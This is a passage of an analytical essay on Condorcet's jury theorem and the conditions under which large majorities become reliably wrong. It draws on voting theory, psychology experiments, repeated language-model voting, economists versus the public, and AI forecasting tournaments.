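Cato argues that restricting the vote to experts would not help if the experts get the same lopsided signals. Cato adds that in state L an electorate voting at random would beat the experts, since it would be right half the time. That comparison holds only if experts are a tiny part of the electorate, because random votes largely cancel out and leave the decision to whoever is not voting at random. With 1,000 of Cato's experts in an electorate of a million and everyone else voting at random, the majority in state L would be right about 34% of the time.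 With 10,000 experts, or 1% of the electorate, it would almost never be right.

### Competent in general and wrong on one question

Cato's voters are right more than half the time across both states together, but wrong more than half the time in one of them. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, draws the same contrast for decision problems in general. Dietrich defines a decision problem as the correct answer together with the circumstances, meaning everything that influences more than one voter. In a trial, the circumstances include the witness reports, the judges' discussion, the room temperature, and any birdsong outside that might put the judges in an optimistic mood.

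Competence on one problem can differ from competence over a class of problems. A judge may be right in most trials but usually wrong when the witnesses are convincing liars. Dietrich objects that defenders of the jury theorem switch between the two. They argue that voters are competent because misleading evidence is unusual, which is a claim about a class of trials. But they argue that voters are independent by holding the evidence and the discussion fixed, which is a claim about one trial. Over the whole class, votes are not independent, because the same evidence can mislead many voters at once. Within one trial the votes may well be independent, but nobody has shown that competence there is above one half.

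Competence on a single problem may also be far from one half. Dietrich considers voters who respond only to shared evidence. Once that evidence is fixed, so is each vote, and each voter's competence is either zero or one. Real voters are less uniform, but an observer who sees that the evidence strongly suggests one answer can infer only that average competence is very high or very low. The observer would have to know the correct answer to tell which. Dietrich concludes that finding out whether voters are competent on a particular problem might be harder than solving it.

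Dietrich and Spiekermann turned this into a new jury theorem. Let the facts be everything that voters have in common on a problem, including the correct answer, and suppose that votes are independent once the facts are fixed. Every voter has the same competence given the facts, but this conditional competence varies from one set of facts to another. The jury theorem then applies where conditional competence is above one half, and the reversal where it is below. Where it is exactly one half, the facts are neutral and the majority is right half the time. Averaging over the facts gives the limit for a very large group:

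probability that the facts favour the truth + ½ × probability that the facts are neutral.

Suppose, for example, that conditional competence is 0.6 on nine questions in ten and 0.4 on the tenth. A single voter is right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. Larger groups do much better overall:

| Number of voters | Right on the nine | Right on the tenth | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
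| 1 | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 88% |
| Very many | almost 100% | almost 0% | 90% |

Across all the questions, the large electorate is right far more often than any of its members. On the tenth question it does far worse, because a single voter has a 40% chance of being right and the electorate has almost no chance. People couldn't tell from the vote count which kind of question it was, because the winning side gets about 60% of the vote every time.

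The limit depends on how often the facts mislead people, not on how badly. For a very large electorate, facts that lower competence to 49% do as much harm as facts that lower it to zero. In the example, raising competence from 60% to 95% on the nine easy questions would not help such an electorate, but raising it from 40% to 51% on the tenth would make the electorate almost always right. This is one reason Dietrich and Spiekermann think their theorem restores the importance of education and public discussion. In Condorcet's version, a large enough crowd of slightly competent voters needs neither, and discussion can even look dangerous because it threatens independence.

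Larger groups do better overall only if competence is high more often than it is low. Dietrich and Spiekermann require that, for any margin, competence exceeds one half by that margin at least as often as it falls short by the same margin. One of their illustrations meets this condition with competences of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 35%, 20%, 10% and 5%. In that example, a single voter has a 57% chance of being right, and the majority in a very large group has a 65% chance.

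They also show that, without the condition, a large group can do worse than a single voter. If half of all problems are easy, with a competence of 0.99, and half are difficult, with a competence of 0.49, a single voter is right 74% of the time. A majority vote in a huge group gets every easy problem right and every difficult one wrong, so it is right only half the time. A government with many advisers like these would do better to consult one of them than to follow the majority.

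*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) extends the theorem to questions that are not yes-or-no. It finds that a group's reliability typically still has a ceiling below one, because there is always some chance that the situation is misleading.

### Whether to presume that voters beat a coin

The ceiling depends on how often facts mislead people, which the theorem leaves open. Dietrich thinks misleading circumstances are the exception. Collecting a person's mistakes produces a class of problems on which that person is nearly always wrong, but over a natural class, such as all criminal trials, Dietrich expects most people to be right more often than not. This is plausible for trials, but it is much less clear what natural class a vote on replacing humanity would belong to.

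Dietrich also argues that competence below one half is unstable, because people who notice that they are usually wrong can start voting for whatever seems wrong to them, and will then usually be right. Romaniega Sancho doubts that people would do this. They would first have to discover that their competence was below one half, but experiments usually find that people are overconfident about their own knowledge. They would then have to be willing to vote against their own opinion, and could easily find an excuse not to.

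A more basic difficulty with the instability argument is that it concerns people who are usually wrong over a whole class of questions. The voters in the ten-question example are right 58% of the time, and reversing all their judgments would lower that to 42%. Cato's voters would likewise fall from 60% to 40%. Neither group has reason to give up a habit that usually works, and they can't recognise the occasions when they should. So the argument gives some reason to expect competence above one half across many questions with feedback, but almost none for a particular question that people will answer once.

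Romaniega Sancho proposes that someone with no evidence about the voters should start from the model with separately drawn competences and a mean of one half. Under that model, the theorem's optimistic conclusion has a prior probability of zero. The proof covers a wide range of distributions, which can differ slightly from voter to voter. It also allows a fixed share of voters to be always right, as long as the others are weak enough to keep the mean at one half. Romaniega Sancho concludes that anyone who appeals to the theorem first needs evidence that the voters are competent.

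The prior probability that the majority is reliably right is zero only if the distribution of competence is exactly balanced around one half. If its density instead rises in a straight line from 0.94 at the bottom of the scale to 1.06 at the top, the distribution is still almost flat, but its mean is 51%. When each voter's competence is drawn separately from it, the majority almost surely becomes reliably right as the electorate grows. With the slope reversed, the mean is 49% and the majority almost surely becomes reliably wrong. Nobody knows enough about voters to choose between these distributions and a flat one. If all voters share one unknown competence, which fits Dietrich's picture of facts that mislead everyone at once, the probability that the majority becomes reliably right is one half. The prior probability can therefore be zero, one half or one, depending on an assumption that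 no evidence supports. Romaniega Sancho's result is a good reason not to presume that competence is above one half, but it is no reason to presume that it is below.

Estlund (2008) reaches a similar position without the mathematics in *Democratic Authority*. He points to Democrats and Republicans in Congress, who systematically oppose each other on many issues. If two parties disagreed on everything, one party's competence would be one minus the other's, so they could not both be better than a coin flip. Estlund thinks either party could easily be the worse one, and the average member of Congress could be worse than a coin flip too. The example shows that a large group of informed people can be below one half. It shows less about the average, because two equally large parties that always disagree have an average competence of exactly one half, whichever of them is right.

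Estlund directs this doubt especially at matters contested enough to need a vote. This restriction matters because it changes the class of questions. Suppose competence is 95% on eighty of a hundred questions, 55% on ten and 45% on the last ten. Over all hundred, the majority in a very large electorate would be right 90% of the time. But people might settle the first eighty without a ballot, since nearly everyone agrees about them. On the remaining twenty, the majority would be right half the time.

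These models don't show that actual voters are below one half. Estlund grants that many voters don't know basic facts about the political system or its officeholders. But he adds that parents also do poorly on questionnaires about how to raise healthy and educated children, and that it is not absurd to think they make good decisions anyway. Evidence that competence is below one half has to come from cases in which people tend to choose the wrong answer, and experimenters have found some.

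Estlund also questions what counts as chance. With three options, A, B and C, a voter who picks the correct one 34% of the time is slightly better than chance. If the ballot offers only "A" or "not A", the same voter must choose A more than half the time when A is correct to beat chance. The presumption that voters beat chance is now much more demanding, though the voter has learned nothing. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund imagines blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and have to say whether the animal is an elephant. A coin flip would give "yes" half the time, but a person who considers how many other animals it might be would have good reason to say yes less often. Many political choices are like this, because an option such as "build a bridge" includes building two lanes or four, now or later.

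In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that the problem is overstated because it arises only when one option is much more specific than the other, as when voters are asked whether someone ate exactly 139 corn flakes for breakfast. Even then, they say, people may be right in most cases where such a question comes up, because the specific answer is usually false.

The reply is correct about people's overall record, but it includes the concession that they can be right less than half the time when the specific answer is true. Suppose that one animal in twenty is an elephant, and that what each man feels is three times as likely if the animal is an elephant as if it is not. Each man should put the chance of an elephant at about 14% and say no. The men are right 95% of the time overall, but they are all wrong whenever the animal is an elephant. In Cato's example, 30% of voters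 choose L when it is correct and only 10% when it is not, so someone who knew the signal probabilities could still work out the truth from the count. The blind men's votes carry no such information, because they all vote no whether or not the animal is an elephant.

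## Experiments in which the majority gives the wrong answer

Psychologists can measure competence directly by asking questions whose correct answers they already know. Most people get most of these questions right. But there are many that most people get wrong, and on those a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to choose the wrong answer.

### Questions that fool most people

In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012), 39 students at the University of Haifa looked at 40 pairs of irregular lines and decided which line in each pair was longer, and another 41 looked at 40 pairs of shapes and decided which had the larger area. Koriat had run an exploratory study to find pairs that would fool most people. The majority was wrong on 8 of the line pairs and 16 of the shape pairs, and on those pairs the average student was right about 26% of the time.

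Luck can't explain much of this result. Koriat sorted the pairs by how the students did on them, so some pairs could have had a wrong majority by luck, but another 50 students later judged the same pairs and did just as badly. They were right 23% of the time on the misleading lines and 27% of the time on the misleading shapes. If eleven students each had a 25% chance of being right about a pair, and erred independently, the majority would be right about 3% of the time.

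The same thing happens with general knowledge. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, studied how people's confidence relates to others' answers, and the 2012 paper reanalyses the data. Koriat gave 41 students 105 two-option questions, many of them picked because they were deceptive. On 48 questions the students split too unevenly for chance to be a likely explanation. The majority was right on 35 of these and wrong on 13, and only 23% of the answers to those 13 were correct. If the students had guessed on all 105 questions, we would expect only two or three wrong majorities large enough to meet that standard.

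The students also stated how confident they were in each answer. Those who chose the majority answer were more confident than those who didn't, although nobody knew what the others had chosen. This held when the majority was right (81% against 67%). It also held when the majority was wrong, so the students who answered incorrectly were more confident than those who answered correctly (71% against 66%). Koriat gives the example of two people who disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, where the more confident person is more likely to be wrong.

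Koriat's explanation is that people answer such questions by recalling a few clues from a shared stock, and feel confident when the clues agree. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that three quarters of the clues people have about Australia point to Sydney, and that each person recalls five at random and gives the answer that most of them support. About 90% of people will then say Sydney, and on average about four of their five clues will agree with that answer. For the few who say Canberra, the average will be only about 3.2, so they will feel less sure.

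The jury theorem applies here too, with clues as the voters. If most of the clues are misleading, someone who thinks of more clues is more likely to be wrong and more likely to feel certain.

Koriat then paired students with similar scores and, without having them discuss anything, checked how each pair would have done by always using the more confident student's answer. On the lines and shapes that most people judged correctly, this gave the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 82% for the better student of each pair. On the misleading ones, it gave the right answer 20% of the time, which was worse than either student alone. Using the less confident student's answer would have been the best of these options, but it would still have been right only 32% of the time.

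*When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015) tested the effect of discussion by having 80 students work with a partner on 16 pairs of lines. On eight of these pairs, most earlier students had answered correctly, and on the other eight, most had answered incorrectly. The students first answered alone, then talked until they agreed. They could look at the lines for as long as they liked. Discussion improved accuracy on the pairs that individuals usually got right and reduced it on the pairs they usually got wrong. Both effects were larger than those of following the more confident student. A second experiment with true-or-false geography questions gave very similar results. On the questions that individuals usually got wrong, discussion also made students more confident in their wrong answers.

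Discussion works better when one person can prove the answer to another. Koriat cites experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which many people switched to the correct answer on a reasoning problem after hearing a good argument for it, however confident they had been in the wrong one. Some political disagreements may be provable in this way, but probably not many.

The British Psychological Society reported that the psychologist Ralph Hertwig, commenting on Koriat's results, asked whether any cues could reveal in advance which problems a crowd will get wrong. With such cues, an outsider would know when to distrust the majority. Confidence alone can't reveal this, since the majority is confident both when it is right and when it is wrong.

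### Bettors who kept choosing favourites

Dietrich argued that competence below one half is unstable, because people who notice that they are usually wrong can start choosing the opposite. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which football fans had strong reasons to notice, since they bet more than $20,000 on games over a full season of American professional football.

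The fans bet against point spreads, which are handicaps for the stronger team. In an example from the research blog Data Colada, the New England Patriots play the weaker Pittsburgh Steelers with a spread of 6.5 points, so a bet on the Patriots wins only if they win by more than 6.5 points. Bookmakers try to set the spread so that each side of the bet has a 50% chance of winning, which makes it very hard to do better than a coin flip and also hard to do worse.

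Simmons and colleagues gave the fans spreads that put the favourites at a disadvantage, so that the underdog was the better bet. The fans still chose favourites more often, even when they knew the spreads were tilted, and the bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the fans explained their wins and losses in ways that reinforced their reliance on intuition.

If favourites beat a tilted spread 45% of the time, say, someone who always backs them will win nearly half of their bets. They will have no long run of failures to learn from, just a slightly poor record that could equally be bad luck. A competence of 45% is therefore hard for a voter to notice, but under the jury theorem it is still low enough to make the majority of a large electorate very likely to be wrong.

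When fans estimated how many points one team would win by, instead of choosing a side against the spread, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate, so they evidently knew enough to predict well. It seems plausible that people asked to bet against a spread answer the easy question of who will win, then fail to adjust enough for the handicap.

### Judging how an AI reached its answer

Voters in a replacement vote would have to judge AI systems partly by what those systems write. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested one part of this ability in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. Many AI models write out reasoning steps before they answer, and the experiment measured whether people can tell which of these steps affect later ones.

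The researchers took reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the later one. They then showed people a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. Exactly one had, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

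The 80 participants all had a university degree and spoke English as their first language, and each answered the same 50 questions. On average they were right 29% of the time, and the best participant scored 48%. A background in science and technology made no detectable difference to accuracy, nor did experience with AI or spending longer on a question.

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. That answer was right on 10 of the 25, or 40%. (The abstract gives 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) This is better than the 25% expected by chance, but ten or more of the answers would be right by chance about 7% of the time.

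On 15 questions, at least half of the participants gave the same wrong answer. These look like real cases of reversal, because the wrong answer would almost certainly win on most of these questions in a much larger group of similar people. Across the whole test, though, the most popular answers scored better than the average participant, as can happen in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model.

Levy and colleagues chose the three wrong options at random from the sentences that had made no difference, whereas Koriat looked for questions that would fool people. Participants' accuracy still varied a lot between the two models, from 38% for DeepSeek-R1's texts to 21% for Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

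The correct answers can be strange. In one question, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restated the problem, including the 60 meters, but the correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A person who picks the restated problem is right about where the number came from, but deleting that sentence didn't change what the model wrote next. The instructions defined the task clearly, so these answers are wrong by the test's standard, but some participants may have been answering the more natural question of which sentence gives a reason for the target. If so, the result shows that a group can go wrong when its members answer a slightly different question from the one on the ballot.

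### Many votes from one language model

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, allow a much cleaner test of the reversal than people do. A model's answers to the same question can differ because they are partly random, so developers often have it answer many times and use the most common answer. Each answer is a separate draw from the same distribution, so the "voters" are equally competent and, once the question is fixed, independent. These are Condorcet's original assumptions, which no human electorate satisfies.

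Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, ran this test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One of their four sets of questions had 500 claims to check, with four possible verdicts on each. As the number of votes rose from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first improved and then got worse, because extra votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. In their example of an easy question, a single answer was right 67% of the time. In their example of a hard one, it was right 34% of the time and gave one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with 101 votes the correct verdict would win less than 1% of the time.

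Accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added when some questions are easy and others are hard. Chen and colleagues analyse a simple case with two options and two levels of difficulty. In one simulation, they set competence at 85% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. If 60% of the questions are easy, a single vote is right 67% of the time, five votes are right 71% of the time, and 101 votes are right only 61% of the time. A few votes are enough to get nearly all of the easy questions right, because 85% is far above one half. Accuracy on the hard questions falls more slowly, because 40% is close to one half, and it keeps falling after accuracy on the easy questions has stopped improving.

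When competence on the hard questions is further from one half than competence on the easy ones, accuracy can instead fall first and recover later as voters are added. A trial with few voters can therefore overstate or understate the accuracy of a large electorate.

Stronger models have the same problem on harder questions. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, taking votes among up to 30 answers. On two of the problems, more votes improved accuracy. On the third, the model gave the answer "2" more often than the correct answer, "4", and accuracy fell as the number of votes grew. List and Goodin's result for several options predicts this, and Yu and colleagues prove a version of it for language models.

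In a separate comparison on that problem, voting among 15 answers succeeded in one of five trials, while having the model repeatedly revise its own solution succeeded in three. Five trials are too few to show that revision is better, but the result fits what Koriat says about reasoning problems. A mathematical solution can contain a visible mistake, and finding that mistake may help more than counting how many solutions share it.

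More recent models make fewer errors on ordinary factual questions but still repeat some of those errors. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 got eight wrong. When each model answered every question three more times, DeepSeek Flash gave the same wrong answer all three times on four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on two of its eight.

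If a wrong answer has at most a 50% chance of appearing each time, it will appear three more times in a row at most one time in eight, so we would expect about one such repeat for each model. DeepSeek Flash had four out of nine, which is good evidence that it was below one half on some of these questions. Claude Sonnet 5 had two out of eight, which is very weak evidence of the same.

Meyer and colleagues also found that the answer key was sometimes wrong, and that automatic scoring had marked seven correct answers as errors. In one case, the key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while the model had correctly answered eight. A faulty key looks like a reversal, because the competent voters all agree on an answer that the tester counts as wrong. A search for questions with large wrong majorities will therefore also find many bad questions.

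### Correlated errors are not the same as reversal

Votes can be correlated across questions simply because some questions are harder than others, even if competence is above one half on all of them. So correlated errors may not be the reason a vote does worse than expected, though people often blame them.

The table compares two invented tests made up of two-option questions. On any given question, the voters err independently of one another. In both tests, average competence across the questions is 75%, and the correlation between two voters' results is 0.21. In the first test, competence is 95% on half of the questions and 55% on the rest. In the second, it is 85% on four fifths of the questions and 35% on the rest.

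| Number of voters | Majority right, competence 95% or 55% | Majority right, competence 85% or 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 11 | 82% | 83% |
| 101 | 92% | 80% |
| Very many | almost 100% | 80% |

With 11 voters, the test with misleading questions even looks slightly better. One has to look at each question to see which test has reversals, because the average and the correlation don't show this.

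In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

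That conclusion is too strong. The vote scored nearly ten percentage points above the 15 models' average of about 75%, and it beat 11 of them. It lost to the best model, but it is a good choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. If all the questions had been equally hard and the models had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Voting therefore helped, but most of its potential advantage was lost.

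The same results also included some real reversals. On 27 of the 305 questions, at most three of the 15 models were right, and on five of those none were. Adding more models like these would make a wrong result on those questions more certain. But some questions were unfair. Of the ten hardest, two required a document the models didn't have, one depended on a court ruling from after their training, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

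Whether a reversal occurs depends on the voters as well as the question. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared repeated votes by one model with single votes by four models from different developers. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, 32 votes by one model gave the right answer to 13, while one vote from each of the four models gave the right answer to 21. The single model kept repeating the same mistakes, whereas different models tended to make different mistakes, which split the wrong votes. Liu also found that accuracy rose steadily as the panel grew from two models to six.

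Different models do share some mistakes. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the four models all gave the same wrong answer 3% of the time, and on a broad test of knowledge they did so 14% of the time. When they were unanimous, they were right 77% of the time on the science questions and 70% of the time on the knowledge test, compared with 99.5% on a set of mathematics problems. Liu found that the shared errors in science came from habits the models had in common, such as reporting a quantity in the unit textbooks usually use. Dietrich and Spiekermann's economists could all make the same mistakes in much the same way.

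These figures may exaggerate how often strong models share errors. The panel's majority was right on only 37% of the science questions and 46% of the knowledge questions. That is surprisingly low for these models, so some of the unanimous errors could come from how the test was run or graded.

### How often majorities are wrong

The experiments show that reversal happens, but not how often it happens in general, because the number of wrong majorities depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. Koriat looked for questions that would fool people. Yu and colleagues left out olympiad problems that were too easy or too hard for the model.

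A better estimate would come from questions drawn at random from some natural class. In one experiment, Koriat paired European countries at random. Sixty students judged which country in each pair had the larger area and which had the larger population, with 90 pairs for each task. They were right nearly 80% of the time, and when two students disagreed, the more confident one was usually right.

Koriat doesn't say how often the majority was wrong in that experiment, but the confidence ratings allow a rough guess. The students who were wrong were more confident than those who were right on nine of the 90 pairs for area and eight of the 90 for population. Since confidence tends to follow the popular answer, these are probably mostly the pairs the majority got wrong. That would mean the majority was wrong on about one question in ten.

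This figure can't be carried over to politics. Students have mostly reliable clues about the sizes of European countries, and nobody campaigns to mislead them. The random pairs also included many easy ones, such as a very large country against a tiny one. On the contested questions Estlund has in mind, the majority could be wrong well over one time in ten.

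## Records of real electorates and forecasting crowds

Researchers can easily learn from polls what voters believe, but finding out whether voters are right is harder because there is no list of correct answers to check against. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, compared the American public's opinions with those of professional economists and concluded that the public is systematically wrong about economics.

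### Voters compared with economists

Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, attacks the popular argument that ignorant voters do little harm because their errors cancel, which he calls the Miracle of Aggregation. If nine voters in ten know nothing about a question and guess, their votes split evenly, and the remaining tenth, who know the answer, carry the election with 55% of the vote. The argument works only if the ignorant are about as likely to err in one direction as in the other. If they are right 40% of the time, the correct option gets 46% of the vote and loses. An informed tenth can outweigh the other voters only if those voters favour the wrong answer by no more than about 56 to 44.

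On some questions, the public leans heavily towards the wrong answer. In a 1995 survey that Caplan cites, 41% of Americans thought foreign aid was one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget. Only 14% thought this of Social Security, which was one of the two.

Most economic questions are too complicated to look up, so Caplan used the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists answered the same questions in 1996. Asked why the economy wasn't doing better, 47% of the public called "too many immigrants" a major reason, while 80% of the economists said it was not a reason at all. The public was also more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, and gloomier about the economy's past and future.

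Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales later found similar disagreements when they compared the answers of 41 senior academic economists with those of a representative sample of US households. Across 19 questions, the average gap between the two groups was 35 percentage points, according to Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else*. About three quarters of the public thought a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing employment, but only 11% of the economists agreed.

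Caplan (2002), in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, decisively rejects the hypothesis that self-serving bias fully explains the gap between economists and the public. If economists held their views only because they are well paid and hard to fire, most of the gap would disappear when they were compared with people who have similar incomes and job security. But the gap shrank only mildly when Caplan adjusted for income, income growth, job security, gender and race. Adjusting for party and ideology made the gap slightly larger, because the typical economist was a moderate Democrat who thought better of markets than most Democrats did.

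These adjustments account for economists' financial interests and politics, but not their training. They would not remove a mistake that every economics student learns, like the one that could lead Dietrich and Spiekermann's economists to miss a recession. Caplan accepts that economists can be wrong, and notes that many supported New Deal policies that modern economists consider deeply misguided. But he presumes that experts are probably right when they disagree with laypeople. That seems reasonable for the effects of a tariff. The presumption is weaker for questions that also depend on what matters and how much, because economists have no special training in that.

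The Overcoming Bias blog post *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* objects to the word "bias" and suggests that people who simply don't know much economics may make correlated errors. Whether bias or ignorance causes the errors makes no difference to the jury theorem, because only the probability of a correct vote matters. The cause does matter for the remedy, since teaching should fix ignorance more easily than a belief that people enjoy holding.

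Caplan thinks people do enjoy these beliefs. It feels better to blame foreigners for a bad economy than to blame oneself, and a voter who does so isn't harmed by the mistake, because one vote almost never changes a policy. Underestimating the benefits of immigration makes little difference to a person's own life, unlike underestimating the dangers of heavy drinking, which can ruin it. If this is right, voters with false beliefs about economics may never get the feedback that Dietrich expects to make them notice and correct their errors.

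### When a biased electorate still chooses correctly

The gap between economists and the public doesn't show whether the public is above or below one half. If 95% of economists and 60% of the public agree with a statement, the gap is 35 points and both majorities give the same answer. If the figures are 80% and 45%, the gap is still 35 points, but the majorities disagree.

The immigration question shows that a ballot's wording can determine whether the majority is right. If the economists were right that immigration was not a reason for the economy's troubles, a ballot asking whether it was a *major* reason would have narrowly produced a correct result, because only 47% of the public thought so. A ballot asking whether it was a reason *at all* would almost certainly have produced a wrong one, since a correct majority would have required nearly everyone in the other 53% to say it was not.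 The "Buy American" question is a clearer case of reversal. If the economists are right about it, the public's average competence is about 25%, roughly the accuracy of Koriat's students on the lines that fooled them.

The public and the economists also agreed, to a modest extent, about which economic problems were worse than others. *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, a post on Caplan's blog Bet On It, compares how seriously the two groups rated 18 possible problems and finds a correlation of 0.30.

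Caplan concedes in a footnote to his 2008 article that biased voters can still choose the better of two options, provided the bias is not too severe. His example is a vote on whether to go to war, in which voters are slightly too hawkish but peace is clearly better. If voters are instead choosing a point on a scale, such as how many immigrants to admit, their bias will make the policy somewhat wrong.

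To put invented numbers on this, suppose that peace is better than war by 10 points on some scale. Voters' estimates of the difference have a standard deviation of 20 points and are on average 5 points too favourable to war. The average voter then thinks peace is better by 5 points, and about 60% vote for it. If the bias were 15 points, the average voter would think war was better by 5, and only about 40% would vote for peace.

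In this model, a majority errs only when its bias is larger than the true difference between the options. An electorate with a 5-point bias can therefore choose an option up to 5 points worse than the alternative, but never one 50 points worse. Small biases matter mainly in close decisions, but if people are badly wrong about what one of the options involves, their bias can be large and so can their mistake.

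The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher Jason Brennan disagree about what this implies for democracy. Landemore argues that, under certain conditions, democracies in which everyone can vote tend to make better decisions than a government of the knowledgeable, even if most citizens know very little about politics. She argues this partly because the best experts often think alike and so make the same mistakes, whereas a large and varied public brings many ways of looking at a problem. Brennan replies that the evidence of systematic error defeats her case, because the conditions it requires are so idealised that real democracies are unlikely to meet them. He adds that the research on diversity better supports consulting many different experts than consulting many people who know little.

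Brennan also thinks he can show that the average competence of voters is below one half. He could then use the jury theorem to argue against democracy, but he declines to do so and calls the theorem a mathematical curiosity.

Brennan is right that we can't assume voters' errors cancel, and surveys like Caplan's show that on some questions they don't. But a list of false beliefs can't establish that average competence is below one half "in general", because competence is defined for a particular question. Voters who are wrong about foreign aid may still choose the better of two candidates, for instance if both have the same foreign aid policy. To show that an electorate was below one half in an election, Brennan would need a standard for judging which option on the ballot was better.

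### Voting as one would with full information

Political scientists have a standard for correct voting that voters usually meet. Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, count a vote as correct if the voter would have cast the same vote with full information about the candidates. They first measured this in a mock presidential primary, where participants learned what they could during a simulated campaign and then voted. When the researchers afterward gave them complete information about two of the candidates, about two thirds said they would keep their choice.

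Nobody can do this with a whole country, so Lau and Redlawsk devised a second measure that uses ordinary election surveys. It scores each candidate on how well they fit the voter's party loyalty, policy views and attachments to social groups, and on their personality and performance in office. The researchers determine where the candidates really stand by averaging the perceptions of the better-informed half of respondents. The candidate with the highest score is the correct choice for that voter.

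In *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk applied this measure to the nine elections from 1972 to 2004. On average, 75.1% of voters chose correctly. The rate ranged from just under 51% in 1980, when a third candidate, John Anderson, made the choice harder, to just over 85% in 2004. Lau (2024) extended the data to 2020 in *ANES Correct Voting*.

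These rates depend partly on the method. In the experiments, the survey-style measure agreed with the voters' own informed verdicts only about 74% of the time, so it probably misclassifies some correct votes as incorrect and vice versa. It also treats party loyalty as one of the voter's values, which gives people some credit just for voting with their party.

A high rate of correct voting is compatible with Caplan's findings. A voter might wrongly believe that foreign aid takes up a large part of the budget, want it cut for that reason, and vote for the candidate who promises to cut it. Lau and Redlawsk's survey measure would count this towards a correct vote, because the candidate fits what the voter wants. The measure tests whether people can match candidates to their own values and opinions, not whether those opinions are true.

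It also doesn't measure competence in the jury theorem's sense, because the correct candidate differs from voter to voter. To apply the theorem, one could define the correct result as the candidate who would win if everyone were fully informed. By that standard, an electorate's average competence can be below one half even though most members vote for the candidate who suits them best. Suppose that candidate A suits 52% of voters best and candidate B suits the other 48%. If 30% of the first group vote for B and 20% of the second group vote for A, about 75% of voters choose the candidate who suits them best, but A gets only 46% of the vote and loses. If both groups had made mistakes at a rate of 25%, A would have won with 51%.

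Real errors seem to be lopsided in this way. Lau and colleagues estimate that, if everyone had voted correctly between 1980 and 2004, Republican candidates would have received about 8 percentage points less of the national vote on average, and Democratic candidates about 6 points more. Both shifts are larger than George W. Bush's winning margin in 2004. It is less clear whether the errors changed who became president, because presidents win by carrying states, and they estimate that people in the most heavily contested states were about 12 points more likely to vote correctly than people in states the candidates ignored.

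People also voted correctly more often when the choice was clearer. Large policy differences between the candidates raised the chance of a correct vote by about 24 points, and a serious third candidate lowered it by about 12. Political knowledge raised it by about 20 points. A ballot with two very different options should therefore be one of the easier kinds to vote on correctly, as long as voters know what each option would do.

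### Forecasts about AI

Forecasting crowds are easier to grade than electorates, because events eventually settle who was right. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, meaning people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to have known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI on four of them:

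| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

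If the organisers had instead held a yes-or-no vote on whether AI would do this well, and each forecaster had voted yes if they thought it more likely than not, most superforecasters would have voted no on each of the four questions. Even if the figures are averages, at most about two in five superforecasters could have put the chance of the QuALITY result above 50%, because a larger share would have pulled the average above 20.1%. On each of the other three questions, fewer than one in five could have done so. The experts would probably have voted no each time too, though the vote on QuALITY might have been close.

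Someone who expected AI to improve slowly would have been wrong about all four, so these failures are closer to one misleading fact than to four independent ones. The test is also harsh because its thresholds are the scores AI actually reached. A crowd that underestimated each score only slightly would still have got all four votes wrong.

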